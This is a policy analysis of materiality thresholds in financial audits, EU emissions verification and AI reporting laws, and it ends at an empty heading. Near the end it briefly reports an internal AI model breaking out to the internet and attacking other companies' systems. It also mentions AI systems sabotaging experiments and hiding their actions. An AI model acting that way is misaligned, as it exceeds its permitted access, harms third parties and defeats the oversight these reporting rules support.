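The SEC staff treat intent as evidence that an error is material, but they do not count every deliberate error as material. A manager who misstates a figure to reach a forecast presumably believes that investors care about the difference, and is in a good position to know. The staff also expect investors to object to any practice that lets management adjust any of a company's profit figures within a fixed margin.

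A small error can be material if it was deliberate. A manager may shift a few thousand dollars to earn a bonus, and investors might not care about the amount. They would still want to know that the manager was willing to falsify a figure, because the same manager is responsible for many other figures that investors cannot check.

The staff also made an argument that does not depend on materiality. US law requires listed companies to keep books that are accurate "in reasonable detail", meaning the detail that would satisfy prudent officials in running their own affairs. Congress introduced this requirement in the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, the law against bribing foreign officials. An error can violate the requirement even if no investor would care about it. To decide whether it does, the staff consider its size, how it arose, what it would cost to correct and how clear the accounting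 rule was.

Suppose a clerk overlooks a supplier's $30,000 invoice just after year-end. The company may be able to leave the error uncorrected, even after the auditor points it out. If the finance chief hides the same invoice to reach a profit forecast, the effect on the accounts is identical, but the company has probably broken the law. The auditor then has to inform management and make sure the audit committee knows, unless the violation is clearly inconsequential. This is true even if another error cancels out the $30,000. The auditor may also have to do more testing or consider resigning.

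Auditors often struggle to tell the two cases apart, as the staff acknowledge in a footnote. The missing invoice looks the same in the ledger whether it was left out by accident or on purpose. Evidence of intent usually has to come from elsewhere, such as messages between managers or a series of errors that all favour the company.

### Errors that build up

Seven years later the staff addressed small errors that a company repeats every year. Suppose the example company earns $20 million before tax each year and its auditor sets materiality at 5 percent of this, or $1 million. Every year the company records $200,000 too little for future warranty repairs. This overstates each year's profit by 1 percent, while the shortfall in the warranty liability on its balance sheet grows by $200,000 a year.

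Accountants had two ways to measure such an error. The current-year method, or "rollover", counts only the part that affects this year's profit. The cumulative method, or "iron curtain", counts everything that would have to change to make the year-end balance sheet correct. According to CFO, accountants had used both for about 70 years.

| End of year | Error under the current-year method | Error under the cumulative method |
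|---|---|---|
| 1 | $200,000 (1 percent of profit) | $200,000 (1 percent) |
| 3 | $200,000 (1 percent) | $600,000 (3 percent) |
| 5 | $200,000 (1 percent) | $1,000,000 (5 percent) |
| 6 | $200,000 (1 percent) | $1,200,000 (6 percent) |

The auditor would approve the accounts indefinitely under the current-year method, but the error exceeds the materiality level in the sixth year under the cumulative method.

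If the company then corrects the whole $1.2 million at once, it charges this year's profit with $1 million of costs that belong to earlier years. That is 5 percent of a normal year's profit, so the correction itself distorts the accounts by an amount right at the materiality level. The SEC's *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 108* (2006) reports that some companies in this position had proposed leaving the error on the balance sheet forever.

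The cumulative method has a weakness too. It measures error only in the year-end balance, which is right once the company has made the full correction. The method therefore shows no error in year six, although that year's profit is $1 million too low. Accounting expert Jack Ciesielski told CFO that neither approach would give the better answer in all circumstances.

Under Bulletin 108, companies must measure each error both ways and correct the accounts if either result is material. If the correction would materially distort the current year, the company revises the earlier years' figures when it next publishes them, but does not have to amend the old reports. The staff let companies that had properly applied just one of the methods switch to the new approach without restating earlier years' accounts.

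The cumulative figure can also be the smaller one. In another of the staff's examples, a company recorded $110 of this year's revenue in last year's accounts and $50 of next year's revenue in this year's. The year-end balance is wrong by $50. The first error lowers this year's revenue by $110 and the second raises it by $50, so revenue for the year is $60 too low. An auditor who had set the level at $55 would find a material error only with the current-year method.

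Whether errors in AI figures would build up depends on how the developer calculates the figures. If it understates the compute used in each of six training stages by 1 percent, the total is also 1 percent too low. But if it multiplies last year's figure by an estimated growth rate to get this year's, and the estimate inflates the result by 1 percent each time, the figure is about 6 percent too high after six years.

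### How companies use the room below the level

Errors below the materiality level matter more if auditors let companies leave them uncorrected. Mondaq's *New SEC Release on Materiality in Financial Statements* describes how, before 1999, auditors would often "pass" on a proposed correction if the error was less than 5 percent of net income. The SEC said in its announcement of Bulletin 99 that a growing number of companies were using "immaterial" adjustments to manage their reported profit. These accounts come from people who dealt with companies and auditors, but do not measure how often this happened.

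In Bulletin 99, the SEC staff mention two studies that the FASB considered in 1980. In one, auditors differed widely in their judgements of materiality, while the other suggested that many used a rule of thumb of 5 to 10 percent of net income. Even if both were right, a company could have learned its own auditor's habits after a few years.

In the study by Choudhary and colleagues, auditors with unusually high materiality levels proposed smaller corrections. They may have waived errors they found, or they may have found fewer errors because they worked fewer hours. More errors would remain in the accounts either way, but the auditor would have known about them only in the first case.

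The 2013 study of tax expense comes closer to testing whether companies exploit materiality thresholds, because it linked cuts in tax expense below the usual thresholds to analysts' forecasts that companies were about to miss. Honest mistakes should not depend on whether a company is about to miss a forecast. But tax expense involves estimates, and the accounting rules may have allowed some of the cuts, so the pattern is stronger evidence that managers steered their figures than that they misstated them.

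At a company that earns 50 cents a share, an error of 5 percent is 2.5 cents, enough to cover most of the shortfalls of 1 to 3 cents that worried the finance chief in CFO's story. Auditors can check the direction of the errors. Honest mistakes should overstate profit about as often as they understate it. If nearly all the uncorrected errors raise profit, or if they change direction in years when the company has profit to spare, the auditor should suspect that someone is choosing them.

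### Is the test too unpredictable?

Companies understandably objected to Bulletin 99. Many had followed the 5 percent rule in good faith, with their auditors' agreement, and the SEC could now tell them after publication that a 3 percent error was material. Mondaq's *A Broader View Of Materiality* (1999) argued that the bulletin contained new interpretations despite assurances that it did not change the law. Lynn Turner, the SEC's chief accountant, maintained that it introduced nothing new.

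The SEC staff conceded part of the complaint. They warned that they might disagree with a company's judgement and that the consequences could be severe if this happened after publication, so they encouraged companies to discuss difficult cases with them beforehand. A company that has to publish its results within weeks may not have time for such discussions.

Judgement also costs money. An auditor can compare an error with 5 percent of profit in a minute, but applying the full list of factors requires knowing the company's forecasts, loans, bonuses and legal duties. The staff expected no increase in costs, reasoning that the bulletin left existing law unchanged. This seems optimistic, because auditors who had relied on 5 percent alone would have had to do more work. The staff did excuse companies from spending large sums to fix small errors, quoting an earlier SEC chairman, Harold Williams,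 who had said that "thousands of dollars ordinarily should not be spent conserving hundreds".

However, a published limit is predictable for dishonest companies too. If an error of 5 percent of profit were always immaterial, the example company could overstate its profit by $1 million in any year without objection from its auditor, and would probably do so when the extra million made the most difference. In Basic, the Supreme Court accepted that a clear rule is easier to follow, but did not think this justified leaving out information that investors would consider important.

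Much of the unpredictability also comes from only some of the factors. Once the correct figure is known, anyone can see whether the error turned a loss into a profit, hid a missed forecast or put the company in breach of a legal limit. Auditors can disagree for much longer about whether a small division is important to investors or how the share price would react. A rule-maker could make the first group of errors automatically material, whatever their size, and leave the second group to judgement. Companies would then know in advance which errors are never acceptable, without being given an amount of error they could always get away with.

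The US system still relies on judgement for both small deliberate misstatements and errors that build up. EY's *Accounting changes and error corrections* (2023), a guide from one of the largest audit firms, still has one section on the misstatements and another on the two ways of measuring the errors.

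## How do emissions verifiers use the 2 and 5 percent levels?

Financial auditors choose their own materiality level, but verifiers of emissions reports in the European Union apply one set by law. Under the EU Emissions Trading System, power stations, factories, airlines and some other emitters must hand over one allowance for each tonne of carbon dioxide (CO2) they emit, or the equivalent amount of another greenhouse gas. Companies get some allowances free and buy the rest. Each company reports its emissions once a year, an independent verifier checks the report, and a national authority uses the figure to work out how many allowances the company owes.

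An emissions report has one main reader with one main decision. For every extra tonne, the company must surrender one more allowance. These facts made it easier for the EU to set a percentage in advance.

### The levels in Article 23

Article 23 of the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2018/2067* (2018), the rulebook for verifiers, sets the level at 5 percent of total reported emissions for plants in category A, which emit up to 50,000 tonnes a year, and category B, which emit up to 500,000. The level is 2 percent for plants in category C, which emit more than that. The category depends on average emissions in the preceding trading period, so a plant can't get a looser level by reporting less in a single year. For airlines, the level is 5 percent up to 500,000 tonnes of fossil CO2 a year and 2 percent above that.

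The European Commission's *Technical information* (2025), a set of figures on the carbon market in 2024, lists 6,186 plants in category A, 1,951 in category B and 567 in category C. The 5 percent level therefore applies to more than nine plants in ten. But category C plants each emit more than 500,000 tonnes, so together they emit at least 283 million tonnes, over a quarter of the 1,033 million tonnes that all plants reported. Their share must be a good deal higher than that, because many emit far more than 500,000 tonnes.

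The materiality level is 20,000 tonnes for a plant that reports 400,000 tonnes (5 percent) but only 12,000 for one that reports 600,000 (2 percent), so the larger emitter has the smaller tolerance in tonnes as well as in percent. The level rises to 25,000 tonnes at the top of category B, which is 500,000 tonnes of emissions, falls to 10,000 just above that limit, and returns to 25,000 only for a plant that reports 1.25 million tonnes.

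The value of these tolerances depends on the price of allowances. At 75 euros per tonne, the average that the European Commission (2025) assumed for 2021 to 2030, the smaller plant's 20,000 tonnes are worth 1.5 million euros and the larger plant's 12,000 are worth 900,000. Auction revenue divided by the number of allowances sold gives an average price of about 65 euros for 2024, which would reduce the two amounts to 1.3 million and 780,000. Prices fell by 29 percent over three months in early 2026, according to *Financial firms keep EU carbon markets moving* (2026) from ESMA, the EU's financial market regulator. A fall of that size would cut the value of a 1.5 million euro tolerance to less than 1.1 million without changing the number of tonnes.

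Because the percentage applies to reported emissions, the rule is slightly stricter on companies that report too little. Suppose a plant's correct figure is 400,000 tonnes. If it reports 380,000, the 5 percent level is 19,000 tonnes and the error of 20,000 is material. If it reports 420,000, the level is 21,000 tonnes and an error of the same size falls below it.

The levels apply to one company at a time. If every plant understated its emissions by just under 2 percent, the reports would omit about 20 million tonnes, though no single error would exceed the level. Honest mistakes at thousands of plants should largely cancel out, but errors with a common cause, such as a fault in software that many plants use, would not.

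A second trading system covers fuel for road vehicles and buildings. Fuel suppliers submit the reports, since nobody could verify every car and boiler. In 2024 the Commission set their levels at 5 percent for suppliers whose fuel causes up to 500,000 tonnes of emissions a year and 2 percent for larger ones. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1192* (2025) amended the verification rules again, leaving these levels unchanged and adding a 5 percent level for two other kinds of report. One is the climate-neutrality report, in which plants show whether they have met the targets in their climate plans. The other covers the warming that aircraft cause by means other than CO2, such as condensation trails. In both cases the Commission chose one level for companies of every size, partly to reduce paperwork.

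| Report | Materiality level | Percentage of |
|---|---|---|
| Emissions of a plant, airline or fuel supplier, up to 500,000 tonnes a year | 5 percent | Total reported emissions |
| The same, above 500,000 tonnes a year | 2 percent | Total reported emissions |
| Data used to allocate free allowances | 5 percent | Emissions, heat, waste gases and the output of each relevant product, each taken separately |
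| Non-CO2 effects of aircraft | 5 percent | Total reported effects in CO2 equivalent |
| Climate-neutrality report | 5 percent | The emissions, emissions per unit or target concerned |

### Why an uncertain figure can be free of misstatement

The rule that matters most for AI figures is the definition of a misstatement. A misstatement is an omission, misrepresentation or error in the reported data, "not considering the uncertainty permissible" under the monitoring rules. Those rules are in a separate law, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2018/2066* (2018).

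A gas-fired power station usually calculates its CO2 emissions instead of measuring them in the chimney. It multiplies the quantity of gas burned by the gas's energy content and by an emission factor, the tonnes of CO2 per unit of energy, then adjusts for carbon that does not burn completely. With a typical emission factor of 56.1 tonnes per terajoule and complete combustion, a plant that reports 400,000 tonnes has burned about 7,130 terajoules of gas. If the gas meter reads 3 percent low, the reported emissions are also 3 percent low.

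The monitoring rules sort measurements into tiers, each with a maximum permitted uncertainty over a year. The rules define uncertainty as a range that contains 95 percent of the values the quantity could reasonably have. The range must account for both random effects and systematic ones, such as a meter that always reads low. The table shows the tiers for the quantity of fuel burned and what each would mean for the 400,000-tonne plant if the meter were the only source of uncertainty.

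| Tier | Permitted uncertainty | Range around 400,000 tonnes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±7.5 percent | 370,000 to 430,000 |
| 2 | ±5 percent | 380,000 to 420,000 |
| 3 | ±2.5 percent | 390,000 to 410,000 |
| 4 | ±1.5 percent | 394,000 to 406,000 |

A plant of this size normally has to meet tier 4 for its main fuels. It may drop by up to two tiers if it convinces the authority that better measurement is technically impossible or unreasonably expensive. Plants in category C may drop by only one.

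Suppose the authority has approved tier 2 for the plant, whose true emissions are 400,000 tonnes. Its meter reads 3 percent low, so the plant reports 388,000 tonnes and saves 12,000 allowances, worth 900,000 euros at 75 euros each. The report contains no misstatement, because the meter is within its permitted uncertainty. If the meter had been exact and a clerk's typing error had removed the same 12,000 tonnes, the report would contain a misstatement that the company would have to correct.

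But companies can't excuse every bad measurement as uncertainty. The authority approves a monitoring plan that describes the measurement method, and the verifier checks that the company followed the plan and that the evidence for the claimed uncertainty is valid. A company that skips a calibration required by the plan commits a "non-conformity", and the verifier must judge whether this caused a material misstatement.

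A plant that cannot meet even tier 1 for an important fuel or material may use its own method if the uncertainty of its annual total is no more than 7.5 percent in category A, 5 percent in category B or 2.5 percent in category C. The materiality levels for the same categories are 5, 5 and 2 percent, so the permitted uncertainty is at least as large as the materiality level in every category. If verifiers had to count uncertainty as error, they could not approve the report of a plant at its uncertainty limit, even if its staff had been careful.

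The verification rules also use uncertainty to settle disagreements between two measurements. When one plant pipes CO2 to another and both measure it, the verifier checks whether the uncertainty of the two systems explains the difference. If it does, both plants should report the average. Suppose the readings are 100,000 and 103,000 tonnes and each meter is accurate to within 2.5 percent. The ranges overlap, so both plants report 101,500. If the second reading were 110,000, the ranges would not overlap, and the verifier would have to check whether anyone had adjusted the figures and, if so, whether the adjustment was cautious and had the authority's approval. A developer and a cloud provider that both record use of the same chips could settle differences the same way.

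One objection to separating uncertainty from error is that 12,000 missing tonnes affect the climate and the public budget equally, whether an inaccurate meter or a typing error caused them. A company also has little reason to replace a meter that reads low but stays within its tier. A reader told that a report is free from material misstatement at the 2 percent level may also wrongly believe that the emissions are known to within 2 percent.

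The best argument for treating errors separately from measurement uncertainty is that they have different remedies. A company can correct a typing error in minutes, but to reduce a meter's uncertainty it has to buy a better meter, and it can't remeasure last year's gas. The EU therefore sets the required quality of measurement before the year begins and checks afterwards whether the company applied the method correctly. The objection about missing tonnes is then a reason for stricter tiers. This approach works only if someone has decided how much uncertainty to permit, as the Commission has for AI training compute by accepting estimates within 30 percent.

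Scientists know how much CO2 a tonne of kerosene produces, but they are much less certain about the warming from condensation trails, which depends on the weather along the route. The Commission nevertheless set a materiality level of 5 percent for the new reports on aircraft. This works because the airline has to use a prescribed method or one that the authority has approved. The verifier compares the inputs with other records, such as air traffic data for the flight path and an international database for the engine type, and does not have to judge whether the method gives the true warming. If the Commission's own software fills in the whole report without any input from the airline, the report counts as verified. For all but the smallest airlines, the verifier of the ordinary emissions report still checks that the flights match.

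A regulator could do the same for research speedup by prescribing a survey and a formula, and an auditor could then check the answers and the arithmetic to within 5 percent. The result might still be far from the true speedup, so the regulator would have to state the method's uncertainty separately.

### From error to opinion

Suppose the verifier of the 400,000-tonne plant samples the fuel invoices and finds that the company left out a delivery of diesel that produced 300 tonnes of CO2, less than 0.1 percent of the total. The company still has to correct the error, because it must correct every misstatement the verifier reports to it. The rules set no minimum size for errors that must be recorded.

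The verifier also has to ask why the error happened. If the company's software drops the last delivery of every quarter, other invoices will be missing too. A financial auditor would estimate the total error from the sample. The emissions verifier instead decides whether to enlarge the sample and which data the company has to correct, so the final report should contain corrected data rather than an estimate of the error.

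The verifier adds up any errors the company leaves uncorrected. For example, errors of 9,000 and 12,000 tonnes that both understate emissions are each below the plant's level of roughly 20,000 tonnes, but together exceed it. The verifier also considers the nature of each error and how it came about, and may treat errors as material even when their total is below the level.

A misstatement of any size is also material if it could affect how the authority treats the report. For example, countries may leave a plant out of the trading system if it emits less than 25,000 tonnes a year and they apply equivalent measures, but the plant has to return if it exceeds that limit in any year. In 2024, according to the European Commission, 15 countries had excluded 621 plants under this and similar rules, and four plants had to return. If a plant reports 24,900 tonnes when the correct figure is 25,100,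 the error is less than 1 percent, but it could determine whether the plant needs allowances.

The verifier can reach one of four conclusions:

- The report is satisfactory.
- It contains material misstatements that the company did not correct.
- The verifier could not get enough evidence, for instance because data were missing.
- Departures from the monitoring plan make it impossible to say whether the report is free from material misstatement.

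A second person who took no part in the work reviews the file before the verifier issues the conclusion. In the verification report, the verifier describes the size and nature of every uncorrected misstatement and explains why it is or isn't material. The authority therefore learns about small errors too, whereas shareholders usually see only the auditor's opinion on the accounts as a whole.

### The authority's own estimate

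If a company submits no verified report by the deadline, or if the report or its verification breaks the rules, the authority estimates the emissions itself. The monitoring rules require the authority to estimate conservatively, using assumptions chosen to avoid underestimating emissions, so companies have a strong reason to keep good records. If the evidence suggested that the 400,000-tonne plant had emitted between 380,000 and 420,000 tonnes, the authority might use 420,000. The company would then owe 20,000 more allowances than at the middle of the range, which would cost it 1.5 million euros.

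The authority must also review uncorrected errors that the verifier considered immaterial, and make its own estimate where appropriate. Suppose the verifier finds the 400,000-tonne plant's report satisfactory but notes an uncorrected understatement of 5,000 tonnes. The authority can add the 5,000 tonnes, and the emitter then has to hand over allowances for them. Emitters gain much less from errors below the level than the companies Levitt complained about, because they may still have to hand over allowances for an understatement the verifier has found.

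Errors that nobody finds still save the company money. As in a financial audit, a looser level lets the verifier spend less time and sample less data, which is likely to leave more errors undiscovered.

Companies can face other consequences. Six countries told the Commission that they stop plants from selling allowances when there are irregularities, and eight said that prison sentences were possible. A company that hands over too few allowances pays a penalty of 100 euros a tonne, adjusted for inflation, and still owes the missing allowances. Authorities imposed such penalties on 31 plants and 11 airlines in 2024. A company can incur this penalty even if its emissions report is entirely correct.

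### How often reports fail

Authorities reject few reports after verification. For 2024, they rejected 37 verified reports from plants, 14 for breaking the rules and 23 for other reasons, and none from airlines. If each of the 8,704 plants submitted one report, authorities rejected about 0.4 percent of plant reports.

Companies may make mistakes more often than the low number suggests, because when a company corrects the errors its verifier finds, the report goes to the authority as satisfactory and is not counted as a failure. The Commission's figures also leave out reports that verifiers found unsatisfactory, so they measure only how often authorities disagreed with a report that had already passed, or found some other fault in it.

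France accounts for 30 of the 37 rejections, and the rest came from Belgium, Lithuania and Poland. French authorities analysed 30 percent of reports in detail, Belgium 10 percent and Sweden 5 percent. Authorities in 14 other places, including the Netherlands, Portugal and Northern Ireland, said they analysed every report in detail, yet 12 of those 14 rejected none. Some authorities may ask companies for corrections where the French would reject the report, but the figures don't show whether this happens.

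National accreditation bodies license emissions verifiers and monitor their work, and 94 verifiers were licensed to verify plants in 2024. Four countries reported a total of 45 complaints about verifiers, five reported a total of 50 breaches of the verification rules, and one verifier had its licence suspended. No comparable body licenses auditors of AI figures, so a regulator that relied on them would also have to decide who checks their work.

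### Other schemes

California's emissions reporting rules set the level at 5 percent of covered emissions for both large and small plants. They also require companies to fix any correctable error the verifier finds, whatever its size. A company that refuses gets a negative opinion, even if the error is far below 5 percent, and the state then assigns the company an emissions figure. Like the EU, California uses the percentage mainly to judge the errors that remain after correction.

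CORSIA, the offsetting scheme of the United Nations' aviation agency, sets the materiality level at 5 percent for airlines that emit up to 500,000 tonnes of CO2 a year on international flights and at 2 percent for those that emit more. An airline with flights under both CORSIA and the EU system can face similar percentages, but they apply to different totals because the schemes cover different routes.

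ISO 14064-3, an international standard for checking statements about greenhouse gases, does not prescribe one percentage. The scheme that uses the standard can set the level. If it doesn't, the verifier has to consider what the intended readers need. This flexibility suits voluntary reports, whose readers may be customers, investors or the company's own managers. But it also means verifiers could choose very different levels for the same report, just as the UK audit firms' levels for the same imaginary retailer differed by more than a factor of ten.

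The broadest of these standards is ISSA 5000, which the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board issued in 2024. It covers sustainability reports as a whole and generally applies to reporting periods that begin on or after 15 December 2026. An auditor of company accounts can add an error in revenue to an error in costs because both are in dollars. A sustainability report may give emissions in tonnes, water use in cubic metres and accidents as a count, and errors in these different units can't be added together. Under ISSA 5000, the practitioner therefore determines materiality separately for different numerical disclosures. For disclosures in words, the practitioner considers which errors or omissions could affect readers' decisions.

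The practitioner can use separate levels and still look at the errors together. As in company accounts, several small errors that all make the company look better can point to bias, even if they are in different units.

The EU's emissions rules set separate materiality levels for the data that determine free allowances. A verifier applies a 5 percent level to the heat figure and to the output of each relevant product separately, so an error in a small product's figure can be material even when a large product's figure is accurate. A report that gives training compute in FLOP and research speedup as a multiple would need separate levels for the same reason.

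## What do AI rules require, and what do they say about wrong figures?

The EU's emissions rules set the measurement method, the permitted uncertainty and the materiality level before a plant reports. AI laws specify much less. They use training compute mostly to decide which developers have duties, and they penalise false statements without setting a minimum size of error. Neither the EU's AI Act nor the laws of California and New York require a figure for research speedup.

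### Training compute in EU law

Under Article 52 of the AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission without delay when a general-purpose model passes the legal trigger of 10^25 FLOP. The developer has at most two weeks from when the model passes the trigger or from when it becomes known that it will.

Developers can usually predict that a model will pass the trigger. The 10,000 chips in the earlier example took about 29 days to perform 10^25 FLOP. A developer that reserves them for a 60-day training run knows from the start that the model will pass the trigger about halfway through. Its notification is due roughly two weeks before that happens, so the compute figure behind it is a forecast.

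If a model is above the trigger, its developer must assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The developer can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can also designate a model below the trigger. An error near the trigger therefore doesn't permanently settle the model's status, but it can delay the duties by months.

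The Act also requires developers to record training compute in their technical documentation and to provide this on request. The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice includes a form for doing so. Developers enter a measured or estimated amount, to two significant figures for the Commission's AI Office and to the nearest order of magnitude for national authorities.

Rounding to two significant figures can change a number by almost 5 percent. A developer that used 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP would write 1.0 × 10^25, which looks as if the model had not passed the trigger. The duty to notify still depends on the unrounded amount. At 9.6 × 10^25, rounding changes the figure by at most about half a percent. An order of magnitude gives national authorities a rough idea of a model's size, but not enough detail to check whether a developer near the trigger had counted correctly.

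These confidential figures matter more now because, according to Chan and colleagues, many leading developers stopped publishing their pre-training compute (the compute used for the first and usually largest stage of training) in 2024.

### Fines for incorrect information

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models under Article 101 of the AI Act, up to 3 percent of yearly worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. One ground for a fine is intentionally or negligently supplying "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information".

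The article has no materiality qualifier. A developer that carelessly reports 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP instead of 2.4 × 10^25 has supplied incorrect information, even though the error changes none of its duties. The Commission doesn't have to impose a fine, and if it does, it must consider the gravity of the infringement and keep the fine proportionate. The size of an error therefore affects how much a developer pays, and probably whether the Commission acts at all.

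Without a published limit, a developer can't plan to stay just inside one, but an honest developer also can't tell how much checking is enough. Unlike the emissions rules, the Act does not separate permitted uncertainty from error, so a developer with uncertain figures has to rely on the 30 percent margin in the Commission's guidance.

The reference to incorrect information appears in the same clause as formal requests from the Commission, and it most naturally covers answers to those requests. A wrong figure in a notification could still lead to a fine, because the same article also allows fines for breaching the Act's other duties.

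### California's ban on false statements

*California SB 53* (2025) sets its legal threshold at 10^26 FLOP of training compute, ten times the EU's. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026), which proposes rules for papers at a large AI conference, counts a model as "frontier" if it passes either threshold. It also treats a claim that a model is below a threshold as a safety claim that needs evidence.

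SB 53 doesn't require developers to file their compute figures. Each developer works out for itself whether the law covers its models. If a developer undercounts its compute, the state may receive no report, so there would be no filed figure to check for errors.

The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* bars developers of frontier models from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers, which the law defines by revenue, also must not make such a statement about whether they follow their own safety frameworks. The ban does not cover statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances.

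SB 53 does not define "materially" or set a percentage for it. A court might borrow the Supreme Court's test, but it would have to replace the reasonable shareholder with some other reader, such as a state official or a member of the public. These readers could care about different errors. The public may only want to know whether a model is dangerous, while an official may have to decide whether to open an investigation.

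The law's definition of catastrophic risk also limits the ban. The definition covers a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars in damage. A developer that exaggerates its compute to impress investors has probably not made a statement about catastrophic risk. Research speedup is more closely related to that risk. Anthropic discussed its speedup in a risk report, and a developer may have promised stronger precautions above a certain speedup. If those precautions start at 2x and the developer reports 1.8x when the evidence clearly shows 2.2x, it has misdescribed both the risk and its compliance with its framework.

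The ban covers statements in general, so it can apply to a figure that no law required. A developer that volunteers a speedup estimate in a blog post on catastrophic risk takes on some legal risk that a silent competitor avoids. The good-faith exception reduces this deterrent by protecting an estimate that turns out to be wrong, provided the developer believed it and had reasonable grounds for it.

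A separate provision, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, sets the penalty for large developers at up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for it. Smaller developers of frontier models also must not make false statements about catastrophic risk, but this provision sets no penalty for them if they do.

According to a September 2025 analysis for the California Assembly, lawmakers cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and added the good-faith exception while the bill was moving through the legislature. For a company that earns tens of billions of dollars a year, $1 million is far below what auditors would treat as material in its accounts. The company would probably worry more about the harm a lawsuit would do to its reputation.

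The table compares how the two laws treat different errors, assuming that the figure falls within the scope of each.

| Error | EU AI Act, Article 101 | California SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Small and deliberate | Fine possible | Penalty only if the statement is materially false or misleading |
| Large and careless | Fine possible for negligence | Penalty possible, since the exception requires the statement to be reasonable |
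| Large, despite good faith and reasonable care | No fine for incorrect information | No penalty for a false statement |

The bottom row differs from financial auditing, where auditors treat a large error as material even if the company did everything reasonable to avoid it, because it would still mislead readers of the accounts. Both AI laws focus on whether the developer deserves punishment. A regulator that wants correct figures also needs a rule on when a developer must correct an innocent mistake.

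### Other American rules

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, treats models that developers use internally much as SB 53 does. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) notes that both laws require confidential quarterly summaries of the risks from such use. The summaries can include how much AI speeds up research, but neither law requires a figure.

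SB 53 does not directly require an outside evaluation. SB 315 in Illinois requires an audit, which raises a practical problem that does not arise under the other two laws. An auditor checking a report that contains numbers must decide how large an error to look for, and so needs a materiality level even if the law does not set one.

A 2023 federal executive order required developers to report on training runs above 10^26 operations, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The White House accord that six technology companies signed in September 2026 provides for internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary.

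### Why research speedup is missing

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, reviewed the rules on automated AI research in a 2026 report. It found that neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires disclosures specific to such research. It noted, for example, that neither law would have required OpenAI to disclose that one of its internal models had reached the open internet and broken into other companies' systems.

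The EU's Code of Practice comes a little closer to requiring an estimate of research speedup. Charnock and colleagues quote a measure under which developers describe how a model "has been used and is expected to be used", including in the development of other models. A developer can comply by writing that its engineers use the model for coding and running experiments, without estimating how much faster the model makes them.

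Two bills in Congress would add reporting requirements for internal models. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would require periodic confidential reports to the Department of Commerce on catastrophic risks from internal use. The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June, would require a report when an internal model has shown, unprompted, that it can "materially accelerate or automate" AI research.

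Under the second bill, whether a developer must report at all would depend on the word "materially". One developer might consider a 1.1x speedup material, since it saves more than a month of work a year, while another might wait for 2x. The government would then receive reports from the more cautious developer and could wrongly conclude that this developer's research was moving faster. A numerical threshold would make the reports easier to compare, but developers would first need a common way to measure speedup.

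### Which figures researchers want reported

IFP wants developers to publish much more about automated research, including how they divide compute between tasks, how often people review AI's work, and how much compute goes to experiments designed by AI compared with those designed by people. It does not recommend requiring these figures by law. It thinks the law should require public disclosure only about risk management, including incidents and the documents that describe how models are meant to behave.

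IFP argues that the commercial risks of openness are manageable, and notes that OpenAI and Google still published detailed technical information in 2020 and 2022. But if no rule requires a figure, a developer can leave it out in a bad year without misstating anything, and an audit can't fix that. Chan and colleagues expect this problem with AI test scores, which companies are likely to publish if they are strong and may omit or report selectively if they are weak.

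Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics and single out four as promising candidates for confidential reporting to governments:

- how far AI takes part in high-stakes decisions, such as whether to start a training run;
- incidents in which AI systems tried to subvert the research process, for instance by sabotaging an experiment;
- how the developer divides its compute between uses;
- compute costs as a share of all research spending.

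Research speedup is not among the four. Chan and colleagues propose that companies regularly survey their staff about it. They consider the answers subjective but not very sensitive, so companies might publish favourable results anyway.

The spending share is the easiest of the four for an auditor to check, since it comes from ordinary accounts. If a developer spends $8 billion on research, $6 billion of it on compute, the share is 75 percent. Chan and colleagues expect the share to rise as AI takes over work from people, but warn that it can also rise for other reasons. If chips became 20 percent more expensive and nothing else changed, the share would rise to 78 percent. A reader could wrongly take that rise as a sign of more automation, even if an auditor had confirmed the figure.

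The count of subversion incidents has the opposite problem. Governments urgently want this information, but AI systems may hide what they do, so the true number could be much higher than the reported one. A 5 percent materiality level would be meaningless if the developer had missed half the incidents.

Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could receive the four metrics as industry-wide totals, which would protect trade secrets. Totals also make individual errors harder to see. If five developers of equal size report their compute and one overstates it by 10 percent, the total is 2 percent too high. That may be accurate enough to track the industry's growth, but a total can't show whether one developer needs closer supervision.

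Charnock and colleagues focus on models that developers use for their own research and other sensitive work. They want a report every 90 days, or sooner if the use of these models changes significantly. The public would get a summary, and regulators or trusted outside experts would get the details. Their list of disclosures covers capabilities, use, safety measures and internal governance, but has no entry for research speedup.

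One of the few numbers on the list is the share of internal inference (the running of finished models inside the company) that goes to these models. Developers could measure it in FLOP, in hours of chip time or in tokens, the short pieces of text that models process. The choice of unit can change the share a great deal. If an internal model handles 20 percent of the tokens but needs six times as much computation per token as the company's other models, a developer could correctly report its share as 20 percent in tokens or 60 percent in FLOP.

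Charnock and colleagues also give priority to the share of changes to the training process that a human expert reviews. If a developer reports 95 percent and the correct figure is 90, the error is about 5 percent of the reported figure. But the share of unreviewed changes is 10 percent, twice the 5 percent that the developer's figure implies. A regulator worried about unreviewed changes should base the materiality level on their share, just as an auditor may base it on profit rather than revenue.

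The proposal leaves "significant change" for later work to define. Charnock and colleagues discuss requiring a new report whenever something invalidates the developer's earlier argument that its models are safe. This resembles materiality in accounting, but it leaves the decision to the developer, who may be slow to admit that the argument no longer holds.

Charnock and colleagues accept that outsiders would struggle to verify the reports, but think developers have weak incentives to mislead because the reports create a written record that could later be used against them. This seems too optimistic, because the companies that Levitt criticised in 1998 also left a written record, which professional auditors checked every year, and some still recorded deliberate errors.

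### What an AI audit could confirm

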